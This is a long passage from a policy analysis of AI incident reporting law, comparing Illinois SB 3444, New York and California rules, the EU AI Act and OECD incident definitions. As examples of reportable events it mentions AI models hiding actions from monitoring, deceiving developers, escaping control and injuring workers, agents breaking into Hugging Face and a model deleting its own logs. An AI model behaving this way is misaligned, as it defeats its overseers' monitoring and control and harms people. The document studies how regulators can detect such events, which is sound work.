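Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, in Illinois on 4 February 2026. It is separate from the similarly named Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Illinois later enacted. Under SB 3444, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report. The bill contained no duty to report incidents, so its recognition clauses could not have replaced an incident report, but they show how a state might write such clauses.

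The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) has one clause for the EU and another for other states. Under section 10(b), a developer would have met the conditions of the liability shield if it had written a substantially similar safety protocol and agreed "to be bound by" the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. As in OpenAI's letter, the developer could instead have made an agreement with a federal agency. Only the federal route required a certificate to the Attorney General, so the state might not have known who was relying on the EU code of practice until somebody sued.

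On a literal reading, a developer that agreed to the Code and then ignored parts of it would still have kept its protection, unless its conduct was reckless. Section 25(b), on other states, was stricter. It covered a developer that "is in compliance with" another state's substantially similar framework, so the developer had to follow the framework, not just agree to it.

But the bill gave no agency the job of deciding which states' frameworks were similar enough, so a court would have had to decide, probably in a lawsuit after a disaster. If other states had copied the clause, a developer could also have claimed to comply in Illinois because it complied in California, and in California because it complied in Illinois, without doing what either law required. A judge would probably reject that argument, and a drafter can rule it out by recognising only compliance with the other state's own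 requirements.

SB 3444 never left committee. Fortune (2026) reported in April that experts thought it unlikely to pass and that Anthropic was supporting a rival bill, SB 3261. OpenAI had endorsed SB 3444, but in May its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill partly because it offered "a pathway toward harmonization with emerging national standards", in testimony that *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces from the publication Transformer. By then both companies had endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261, which is now law in Illinois. The last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is the bill's return to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, after the Senate had extended its committee deadline three times.

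Critics attacked the liability shield, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of what legislators thought about recognising foreign reports. Their choice in SB 315 is slightly better evidence, since its section on equivalence covers only federal rules despite the broad heading "Interoperability".

### What the EU does with foreign reports

The AI Act does not recognise incident reports filed outside the Union. Two paragraphs of Article 73, in the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, reduce reporting where another regime already applies, but both refer only to EU legislation. Paragraph 9 covers Annex III systems, such as those used in recruitment, whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Paragraph 10 covers medical devices. In both cases, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights,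 because the other regime is expected to cover the rest.

Article 55, which applies to the developers of the largest models, has no equivalence provision, so a developer that has reported a death to all three states must still report it to the European Union.

The two articles also treat incidents outside Europe differently. Under Article 73, the provider reports to the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know the exact location, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses the business location of the organisation using the system. When a high-risk system injures somebody in Ohio, the provider probably doesn't have to report it, because the incident didn't occur in a member state. Article 55 has no such limit. As worded, it should require providers to report a death in Chicago to the AI Office if it involves a model on the European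 market. This strengthens the case for a US state to rely on European reports, because they should include American incidents.

### Could an EU report stand in for a New York one?

Suppose New York amended its equivalence clause to include foreign rules, and a developer that had signed the Code declared that it would report under the Code instead. The Code would easily meet the condition about purpose, since its safety chapter is about severe risks from the most capable models. Whether its reporting rules are "substantially equivalent" depends on what triggers a report, when the report is due and what it must contain.

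Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that the European term is much broader than California's, which New York copied. But that breadth would not help New York if the European term left out the events New York wants reported. In every row of the table except the last, the European and New York deadlines are assumed to start running at the same moment.

| Event | New York's rule | EU Code | If New York relied on the EU report |
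|---|---|---|---|
| A model used inside the company hides its actions from monitoring, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours | No report, unless it is a serious cybersecurity breach | It would probably never hear |
| An unreleased model escapes control and injures a technician | 72 hours | Doubtful, because the AI Act exempts work before release | It might never hear |
| An agent escapes control and bruises a warehouse worker | 72 hours | Probably no report | It would probably never hear |
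| An agent escapes control and breaks a worker's leg | 72 hours | 15 days | It could hear 12 days later |
| An agent escapes control and kills a worker | 72 hours | 10 days | It could hear 7 days later |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and months later an attack using them kills a patient | 72 hours after the company has reason to link the theft to the death | 5 days after the company learns of the theft | It could hear months earlier |

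The first row shows the most serious loss, because extra European reporting on pollution or discrimination would not replace an early warning of deception. The loss in the second row is almost as serious, because developers run their riskiest tests on models they haven't released.

The gap on injuries is narrower than the text of the AI Act suggests. In its draft, the European Commission counts a temporary impairment of a body structure or function as serious harm to health, which would include a broken leg and probably a broken finger. The draft doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the AI Office could interpret "serious harm" differently for them. The draft would also limit reports to harm arising from a system's intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. New York's definition has no such limit, but a developer that tests whether its models can help with weapons could hardly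 call that misuse unforeseeable.

The delays in the table are maximums. The European report would sometimes arrive first, because New York's deadline can start later. If a worker dies and the evidence of lost control emerges eight days after the company learns of the model's involvement, the European report is due on day 10 and New York's on day 11. But the Code has no counterpart to the 24-hour notice of imminent danger.

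The content requirement is the easiest part of the test to meet. The European report is much fuller than New York's. It lacks only the reasons the event meets New York's definition and whether the event involved internal use, and a short cover note could supply both.

An outside rule passes the test suggested earlier if it would reveal nearly all the incidents that the state's rule would. The Code fails because it would miss too many incidents involving deception or unreleased models. European rules are an even worse substitute when a developer hasn't signed the Code, because that developer has no fixed European deadline and probably no duty to report stolen weights.

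### Whether a foreign clause would be worth having

A state could still recognise European reports for part of its definition of an incident. Article 73(9) is a useful model because it accepts another regime's report for most kinds of harm and keeps a separate duty for the kind that the other regime might not cover. New York could accept a copy of the European report for deaths and serious injuries, and keep its own rules for deception, unreleased models, minor injuries and 24-hour notice. It would also have to require the European report before the European deadline or accept later notice.

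The benefit to developers would then be small. A company would avoid writing a few paragraphs for some incidents, but its lawyers would still have to check every event against New York's definition to see whether an exception applied.

The extra detail in European reports is a weaker reason for recognition because New York could get it another way. Its office can already consider rules that require further information after an incident, and it could use that power to ask for a copy of the European report on any critical safety incident while keeping its own 72-hour report. Copies of reports on thefts of model weights that caused no harm would be even more valuable, but the office may not have the power to require them, and New York's confidentiality rule, which protects reports of critical safety incidents, may not cover them. The legislature would probably have to extend both the power and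 the rule.

Relying on EU law would also tie New York to decisions it has no part in. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, for example, probably left Article 73 with nothing to cover until December 2027. A state that had accepted Article 73 reports in place of its own would have lost them for that period. The amendments left Article 55 in force, but later amendments might not. New York's clause would require the office to revoke its recognition once the foreign rule no longer qualified, but the office would have to follow European law closely enough to know when that happened.

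Enforcement would also be awkward. If the foreign clause worked like the federal one, a breach of the Code would violate New York law, and the state's Attorney General would have to prove in a New York court that a company had misapplied a European document. New York judges routinely interpret federal rules, but they would have little guidance on the Code beyond the AI Office's practice, most of which is confidential.

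The case for recognising reports is stronger between states than with the European Union, because the states' definitions match and their courts are used to each other's laws. California could start by accepting copies of New York and Illinois reports, which would reach it sooner than the reports it requires now. For European reports, asking for copies seems better than accepting them as substitutes.

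## Writing OECD terms into statutes

Governments that won't accept each other's incident reports could still describe incidents in the same terms, which would make the reports easier to compare and count. The OECD published a vocabulary for this purpose in May 2024. Its wording closely matches the EU's term "serious incident" but is a poor match for the American term "critical safety incident".

### The five OECD terms

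An expert group developed the terms. Its co-chairs included officials from the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, give five definitions, which they label as drafts. The basic one is "AI incident", an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

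- injury or other harm to the health of one or more people;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The other four terms differ from this one in whether the harm has happened or could plausibly happen, in how severe it is, or both.

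| Severity | Harm has happened | Harm could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any | AI incident | AI hazard |
| Serious | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

Suppose an AI system in a hospital recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. If a nurse notices in time, the event is a serious AI hazard, because Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards and the dose could have killed the patient. If the patient takes the drug and feels ill for a day, it is an AI incident. If the patient dies, it is a serious AI incident. If the same fault poisons hundreds of people in one town in a night and the town's hospitals can't treat them all, the event is an AI disaster.

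The OECD terms are broad enough to cover psychological harm, deliberate misuse, and financial or reputational harm to a company. They can also apply before a model is released, since training it on proprietary material could infringe copyright. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious, and they don't specify how likely a harm must be before it is "plausible".

### "Serious AI incident" and the EU's "serious incident"

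The two definitions are similar because the OECD modelled its own on the text of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. The differences are small but could affect whether a particular event meets one definition or the other.

| Element | EU: serious incident | OECD: serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | An "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system | An event, circumstance or series of events in the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems |
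| Causal link | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | The same |
| Harm to people | A person's death or serious harm to a person's health | The same, and serious harm to the health of groups |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of its "management or operation" | Serious and irreversible disruption of its "management and operation" |
| Rights | Any infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | A *serious* violation of human rights, or a *serious* breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
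| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |

Read literally, the "and" in the OECD's infrastructure row requires a disruption of both management and operation, which probably nobody intended. The version of the AI Act that Perset and Aranda reproduce also had "and", but the EU's final text has "or".

The OECD definition of an AI incident covers some harms that the European Commission's description may not. The AI Act doesn't define "incident", but the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 describes one as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Suppose a police force unlawfully uses a face recognition system to identify protesters, and the system works perfectly. The OECD definition covers this because it includes harm from the *use* of a system. Under the Commission's description, a provider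 could argue that no incident occurred because the system performed as planned.

The definitions differ most on rights. The OECD requires an infringement of rights to be serious in itself, and the Act doesn't. Under the Commission's draft, only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" would be reportable (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). The draft's grounds are that the duty covers only *serious* incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action.

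That reading is narrower than the OECD's definition. Suppose police jail an innocent man for a month because a face recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Under the plain wording of the Act, a provider should report this if it infringed his protected rights. It would probably also be a serious AI incident in the OECD's sense, because a month in jail is serious for the man himself. Under the Commission's draft, it would probably not be reportable because harm to one man is not large in scale, although frequent false matches of people from one ethnic group would be reportable.

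The draft is hard to reconcile with one of its own examples of indirect harm under the definition, in which a credit scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. A court might also reject the narrow reading because the EU's legislators used "serious" in the other three categories but not in this one. The Commission's best answer is that a trivial breach shouldn't qualify, because the term being defined is "serious incident". That supports requiring seriousness but not large scale, so the OECD wording seems the better compromise.

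### Why "critical safety incident" has no single OECD counterpart

Three of the four parts of the American definition require harm, so events that meet them are usually AI incidents in the OECD's terms. The fourth covers deception, which is a hazard if it causes no harm.

The OECD's term "serious AI incident" covers a death caused by thieves using a model whose weights they stole, or by loss of control of a model. The states' term "critical safety incident" also covers any "bodily injury" from these causes, so a bruise that a robot inflicts after a model escapes control can be a critical safety incident but only an ordinary AI incident for the OECD.

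When a catastrophic risk materialises, the event is a serious AI incident but not necessarily an AI disaster. The states use numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 casualties, while the OECD considers whether a community can cope. A cyberattack that costs a bank $2 billion might not disrupt any community, while an attack that kills 20 people in a remote village and closes its only clinic could be an AI disaster.

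A model that deceives its developer without harming anyone creates an AI hazard in the OECD's terms. If the deception meets the states' definition, the hazard is almost certainly a serious one, because a materially increased risk of mass casualties could plausibly lead to someone's death. But many serious AI hazards fall outside the states' definition because they involve no deception, and "could plausibly lead to" is also a lower bar than a demonstrated and material increase in catastrophic risk.

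The OECD terms can also exclude an event that the state definition might cover. If burglars injure a guard while stealing a server that holds a frontier model's weights, a literal reader of the state definition could say that the unauthorised access resulted in bodily injury. Under the OECD terms, the injury would not be an AI incident, because no AI system's development, use or malfunction led to it.

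A state that replaced "critical safety incident" with "serious AI incident" would lose its only early warning about deception. The new term would also cover thousands of events involving small systems, unless the state kept its computing threshold. Using "serious AI incident or serious AI hazard" instead would keep the warning but make the definition much wider than the one legislators chose.

The four invented events from the comparison of terms show the same split.

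| Event | OECD label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: an AI agent ruins $300 million of medicine | Serious AI incident | A malfunction led to serious harm to property |
| B: thieves copy a frontier model's weights | AI hazard, probably serious | The thieves' later use of the model could plausibly hurt people |
| C: a chatbot's replies contribute to a user's death | Serious AI incident | The use of an AI system indirectly led to a death |
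| D: a model hides its actions from monitoring | AI hazard, serious if the model is capable enough | No harm followed, but a model that defeats monitoring could plausibly cause some |

The classification of Event B is the least certain. Perset and Aranda treat violations of industrial property rights as harm to property, which might include the theft of a trade secret. But an AI incident requires harm that comes from an AI system, and here people stole a file. If an AI agent had carried out the theft, the event would already be an AI incident.

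In event C, the conversations may have been an AI incident weeks before the user died, because psychological harm counts as harm to health.

A law that used only the OECD's incident terms would not cover events B and D, the two hazards. A regulator of frontier models would most want to hear about those two events early.

### The common reporting framework of 2025

The OECD followed its definitions with a standard set of questions for incident reports. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible questions, or criteria, from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI incidents monitor, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 to cover missing details.

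Of the resulting 29 criteria, only seven are mandatory. The state laws ask for some of the same information.

| Mandatory OECD criterion | Do the three state laws require it in a report? |
|---|---|
| Title | No, but it is trivial to add |
| Description of the incident | Yes, as a short and plain statement |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Partly, in the reasons the event qualifies |
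| Who is submitting the report | In practice, yes |
| Supporting material | No |
| Severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or other | No |
| Type of harm | No |

The optional criteria include the date of the event, the country where it happened, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed it, probably because anybody can file a report, including a bystander who doesn't know which model was involved. A regulator that receives reports from developers has no reason to leave these criteria optional, and the states already require the date.

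The optional criteria also cover how autonomous the system was and whether several AI systems interacted, which would have helped to describe the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. No criterion specifically covers whether the model deceived its developer or whether the company was using it internally, so a developer would have to explain both in the free text. The mandatory question on type of harm is awkward for hazards because the developer in event D, for example, would have to choose a harm that hadn't occurred.

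The framework standardises the contents of a report, but each country decides who must report, which events they must report and how soon. Perset and colleagues describe it as a complement to national rules, and they expect some authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory. Two countries could use the same form even if one required reports only of serious AI incidents, within 15 days, and the other required reports of serious AI hazards as well, within 72 hours. Their totals would not be comparable, because only the second country's would include hazards. The severity field would at least let a researcher remove the hazards before comparing the figures.

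### Alignment in Europe and in national laws

The European Commission says it seeks to align its approach to serious incidents with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. The draft guidance limits this to "wherever possible" and quotes the OECD definitions in a footnote. Much of this agreement is circular, since the OECD had based its definition of a serious AI incident on the AI Act.

The guidance still seems to be a draft as of 6 December 2026. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the guidance as a draft in a summary that already gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems.

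The delay does little immediate damage, because providers probably won't have to report under Article 73 before December 2027. But the EU's narrow reading of rights is still a proposal, and it could change after another legislature has copied it.

Some laws already use OECD wording to define AI, but not to define AI incidents. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the only binding international treaty on AI, bases its definition of an AI system on the OECD's. California's SB 53 also follows the OECD in defining an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. However, SB 53 bases its definition of an incident on catastrophic risk, which the OECD vocabulary doesn't include.

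California's yearly review of definitions is unlikely to change this. The Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still reflect, among other things, widely accepted national and international standards. It doesn't have to review "critical safety incident", the term to which the OECD's incident papers are most relevant. In New York and Illinois, the duties involving international standards concern companies' safety frameworks, not the states' definitions.

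### What twenty jurisdictions require

Outside Europe and the United States, the problem is more often that there is no duty to report AI incidents than that legal terms differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier model developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It excludes the United States and China.

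Five researchers read the primary texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and recorded individual provisions in four areas, including serious incident reporting. They used the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident as the test. A provision counted if it created a duty to notify and its trigger included at least one of the OECD's serious harms. When a completed search found no such provision, they recorded a "confirmed absence". Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

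The result was 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 of them operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences. The records don't correspond one-to-one to countries, so 78 absences don't mean that 78 governments lack a duty. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the duties that come from EU law, so ten jurisdictions have no duty of their own.

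The 27 "operative" provisions include recommendations and provisions in bills that have not passed. Schwab and colleagues looked for an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen of the provisions have no consequence. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence: Article 73 of the AI Act, the related provision that the Digital Omnibus added for systems under the AI Office, and a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI. Even this count may be too high, because the researchers treat Article 73 as backed by fines in EU law, but the penalty for breaching it depends on national law.

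Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding requirement in force for model providers to report serious incidents. South Korea comes closest to the frontier laws in other respects, with a computing threshold and binding duties on providers, but its only incident reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

Several countries route AI reports through existing channels, such as those for cyberattacks or financial crime. This is quick to set up, but the channel's original triggers still apply. If an AI system injured someone without causing a data breach, an outage or a suspicious transaction, nobody would have to report it. Israel avoided part of this problem by telling financial firms to file a report when generative AI or deepfakes give rise to suspicion. A country could address the problem more broadly by adding the harms the OECD classes as serious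 to an existing list of triggers.

The researchers acknowledge that using the OECD definition as the test excludes duties to report near misses and other hazards. A country with a rule only about deception would therefore appear to have no reporting duty. California's rule on deception would have failed the test if the state had been in the sample. The study includes two partial exceptions. Korea's financial guidelines call for a report when an incident that could spread through the financial system *may* occur. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a near miss can reach the AI Office through an update to a company's safety documents, if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss undermines the case for the model's safety.

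The study covers only rules with a link to general-purpose AI and excludes defence and national security. It also doesn't count how many laws have copied the OECD wording, because the researchers used the OECD's definition to assess the laws. But its main finding makes the OECD terms more useful than they seem in California or the EU, because a country with no reporting duty has no existing definition to reconcile with them.

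### Copying, citing or mapping

To use the OECD terms, a drafter can copy the definition into the statute, refer to it, or keep a local definition and match it to the OECD labels.

**Copying** gives companies and courts a complete text in one place. The main drawback is that the OECD didn't write its definitions to support fines. "Serious" has no threshold, "plausibly" has no test, and "harm to communities" has no clear limits. The legislature or a regulator would have to fill these gaps, and each country would probably do so differently, so two countries with the same statutory wording could receive very different reports. The European Commission has already drafted a test for property. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Read literally, this makes the destruction of a €30 kettle serious, although a footnote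 adds that monetary value should generally count.

Copying also fixes the wording as it stood at the time. A statute that copied the 2024 wording would include the phrase "management and operation", which the EU has since dropped. Using "AI hazard" as a reporting trigger would require a report of every near miss, including the hospital dose that a nurse corrected.

Citing the OECD definition keeps the statute short, but the drafter must decide which version applies. If the statute cites the May 2024 definition, later OECD revisions won't apply, and a company has to find an OECD paper to learn its duties. If it cites the definition "as amended", the OECD's committee could change what a company must report without a vote in the legislature. American state courts have often rejected laws that adopt an outside body's future changes, because only the legislature may make law. A $1 million fine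 based on a draft definition in an international working paper would invite a constitutional challenge. Citation also suits the OECD's definitions less well than it suits a technical standard. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious, so the statute would still have to define that.

Mapping keeps the legal trigger unchanged and adds an OECD label to each report. An agency would need to add severity, type of harm and supporting material to the existing state forms. New York's office could probably ask for these under its power to require further information after an incident. The California and Illinois agencies could add them as optional fields without waiting for the legislature. The yearly public summaries could then give the number of serious AI incidents and serious AI hazards alongside the state's own categories, so readers could compare California's figures with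 those of any other government that used the labels.

Mapping can't reveal an event that nobody had to report. California's figures would still omit thefts of model weights in which nobody was hurt. Mapping also creates work, because the developer or an official has to choose the label. Developers have a reason to choose the milder one, so officials should be able to correct it.

Mapping is the best of the three options for California, New York and Illinois, because they already share a definition and would lose that consistency by replacing it. Copying is probably better for a country with no reporting duty. It should copy the OECD terms "serious AI incident" and "serious AI hazard", write its own thresholds for seriousness, and require reports only for a short list of hazards, such as stolen weights, loss of control and deception of the developer. Without that list, developers would have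 to guess which of their many near misses could plausibly have killed somebody.

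## Whether a shared definition is achievable

Governments that want a "shared definition" of an AI incident could mean any of four things:

- a shared vocabulary, such as the OECD's "AI hazard", for describing events;
- a shared reporting trigger, which decides whether a company has to report;
- a shared report format, meaning the questions a report must answer;
- shared escalation criteria, by which one government decides to pass a case to others.

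Governments can agree on one part of a definition without agreeing on the others. The OECD's terms already supply most of a shared vocabulary, and any government can use them as labels without changing anyone's duties. The reporting trigger is the hardest part to share, because changing it changes who can be fined.

### The case for a single trigger

Sidhu and colleagues separate definitions from taxonomies, the category schemes researchers use to sort incidents. Taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. One sorts incidents by technical cause and another by the harm that followed, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts several. But each legal definition fixes obligations, so when two apply to the same company, its lawyers have to work through both. Sidhu and colleagues therefore conclude that definitions "must ultimately be reconciled". They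 don't measure this burden, however, and their list of open problems includes whether to standardise definitions at all.

A single trigger should also make national figures easier to compare, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But one entry can describe a single death or a warning about thousands of users. When they estimated the number of conversations instead, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

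Both counts came from the same database. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how often people report incidents, how many people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. Regulators would have to agree on what they are counting and what triggers a report. Mengesha and colleagues think this is easier now, before national regimes become established.

### What New York copied

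New York's change of wording shows that governments can reach a common trigger quickly and without a treaty. The United States went from two competing definitions to one shared by three states in a little over nine months, from September 2025 to July 2026.

Copying also spread a gap to New York, whose first text could cover stolen model weights before anybody was hurt. Under the copied text, the duty to report begins only with an injury. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that this threshold is poorly placed because a developer can see that its weights have been taken but usually can't see what the thieves do with them. It may therefore never learn of the harm that would make the theft reportable.

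California's legislators chose this limit deliberately. But when three states use the same definition, all three miss any incident it leaves out. If New York had kept its first text, at least one American office would have heard about such a theft. The change did have a benefit, because it removed the requirement of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, which would have caused disputes of its own.

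The FRONTIER Act in Congress borrows the states' definition and closes its gap, and any state could do the same. But New York and Illinois copied California's wording without linking their laws to California's, so amending California's law doesn't change theirs. If California extends its reports to harmless losses of control, as Governor Newsom has asked agencies to consider, the three definitions will differ again until the other two legislatures act.

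That kind of difference is fairly easy to manage because California's wider definition would cover every event the other two cover. A company that found nothing to report under California's definition could stop there. The difference between the European and American definitions is harder to manage because each covers events the other doesn't.

Governments could agree on a common core of events that every law covers, and let each law add more. For frontier models, the core might be deaths and serious injuries, stolen weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer. The American states would have to drop the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. In Europe, the Commission could try to add deception through the Code of Practice. That would be much easier than amending the AI Act, but it would bind only signatories.

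### Why different aims need different triggers

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights across the whole economy, while the state laws cover catastrophes involving a few very large models. If California adopted the European trigger, its emergency office could receive reports about unfair recruitment software, which it has no power or expertise to act on. Under California's trigger, people in Europe rejected by that software would lose a protection the Act was written to give them.

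The range of aims is wider still outside Europe and the United States. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, July 2025) counted China as the only jurisdiction besides the EU with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 regulation requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government. Chinese and Californian officials could agree on a form or a list of terms, but they seem unlikely to agree on "illegal content" as the trigger for a report.

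Wei and Heim also compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They distinguish systems for learning, which help an industry avoid repeating mistakes, from systems for accountability, which hold somebody responsible. Accountability systems depend on penalties, but learning systems depend on people volunteering their errors, which they are less likely to do if the recipient can fine them. Few systems do both, and Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate ones. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

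The state AI laws try to serve both aims with one report, which affects how well a shared trigger would work even where the wording is identical. In California the report goes to an emergency office that may or may not pass it on, while in Illinois it goes straight to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer, so a company with a doubtful case has more reason to read the definition narrowly there.

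The argument from different aims is convincing for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which have little in common with a law about catastrophes. It is much weaker for the laws of the three American states, which share the same purpose, and for the European rules on the most capable models, which also target severe risks. If any definitions are worth reconciling, they are the ones in those four sets of rules.

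### A broad trigger for short reports

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), propose that the events that trigger a report should depend on how burdensome the report is. The reports that states now require take a few sentences, so they could cover a wide range of events. The narrow categories in today's laws would then decide when a company owes a more demanding disclosure.

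For the short reports, Arnold and Llerena would ask which events are most likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Their candidates are:

- events that nobody expected;
- signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous areas, such as biology and hacking;
- failures of a company's safety or security measures.

Theft of a model or loss of control would be reportable even without harm. Deception would also be enough to require a report, but reporting would no longer depend on proving deception or loss of control.

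The fuller disclosure would have to answer the questions outsiders still had after the Hugging Face breach. These include how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, which safeguards the company had removed, how long the company took to notice and stop the attack, and when it planned to restart the models. To avoid distracting engineers during an emergency, a law could require only a simple notice at first, with the details due after the event ends or when officials request them. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

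In the invented case of stolen model weights, the scheme would require a short notice soon after the theft. Officials could then ask whether the stolen model was dangerous, and if the thieves caused a death months later, the scheme would require the full disclosure. The developer of the model that deleted its own log entries would also need to file only a short notice, and wouldn't have to decide in the first few days whether catastrophic risk had "materially increased".

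"Unexpected" is a poor test for a duty backed by fines of up to $1 million, because a developer could always claim that its engineers had partly expected the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting an agency define and revise the categories by regulation, dropping types of event that have become well understood. California would need new legislation to do this, because its current law doesn't let the emergency office rewrite the definition.

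The number of reports is another concern. Under a broad trigger, the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to California's Attorney General would have produced short notices that an office could read in a few days. But New York's new office has barely begun hiring, and the number of frontier models will probably grow quickly. Without staff to sort the reports, a broad trigger would mostly produce records that no one uses.

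Companies might also test less if they had to report every surprise. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. They would also allow anonymised and aggregated reports, but anonymity fits badly with the rest of their plan because officials can't ask an unnamed company for the details.

Even so, two tiers would make it easier for governments to agree, because they could share the lower trigger and keep their own upper ones. A company would apply one simple test in the first hours and could leave the harder legal questions, on which the laws differ, for later.

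### What aviation and nuclear safety share

Aviation has come closest to a shared definition. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flight, defines an "accident" and a "serious incident", in which an accident was highly probable. It also settles details that AI laws leave open. A death counts if it follows within 30 days. A fracture counts as a serious injury unless it is a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. The same rule in AI laws would settle whether the warehouse worker's broken finger counts. After an accident, the country where it happened must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft.

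Countries kept their own penalties and voluntary reporting schemes, and they can formally declare that their rules differ from the annex. The annex also separates investigation from punishment, since the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Gomez and colleagues consider this rule essential to getting enough reports to make near-miss data useful.

Aviation also had advantages that AI lacks. A crash has a place and a time, and other people usually see the wreckage. When a model wrote posts on an abandoned website for two months, it left no such evidence, and outside researchers noticed before any monitoring system did. A shared definition can't help if the company that must apply it doesn't know anything has happened.

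Nuclear regulators share a scale for rating events, but it does not determine when a country must notify others. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. Countries use it to tell the public how serious an event is. The duty to notify comes from a separate convention, adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. It applies if radioactive material from an accident could cross a border, even if the accident is mild at home.

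Keeping severity ratings separate from the duty to warn was useful during the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japan's regulator first rated the accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the earthquake. If neighbouring countries had been entitled to a warning only at level 7, they would have waited that month. The same reasoning supports using the OECD's severity labels to describe AI incidents but not to trigger reports, because early estimates of severity are often wrong.

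### What cybersecurity and finance share

Cyber incident reporting in the United States shows that harmonisation can stall even within one government. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber reporting, required the Department of Homeland Security to study the problem. The department's 2023 report, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. It proposed a model definition of a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline and a common form.

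The department could recommend these but couldn't impose them. Each agency works under its own statute and for its own purpose. Two months before the report came out, for instance, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors. An intrusion into the controls of a power station might alarm the government but hardly matter to shareholders, so a single definition would have served one of the two agencies badly. Three years after the report, CIRCIA's own rule is still unfinished.

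Financial regulators took on the easier task of standardizing terms and report formats. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, concluded in 2023 that a one-size-fits-all approach to cyber incident reporting was neither feasible nor preferable. It had already published a common lexicon, and in April 2025 it added the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, a standard set of fields for initial, intermediate and final reports. Each authority still decides which incidents are reportable, how soon they must be reported, and which parts of the format to use.

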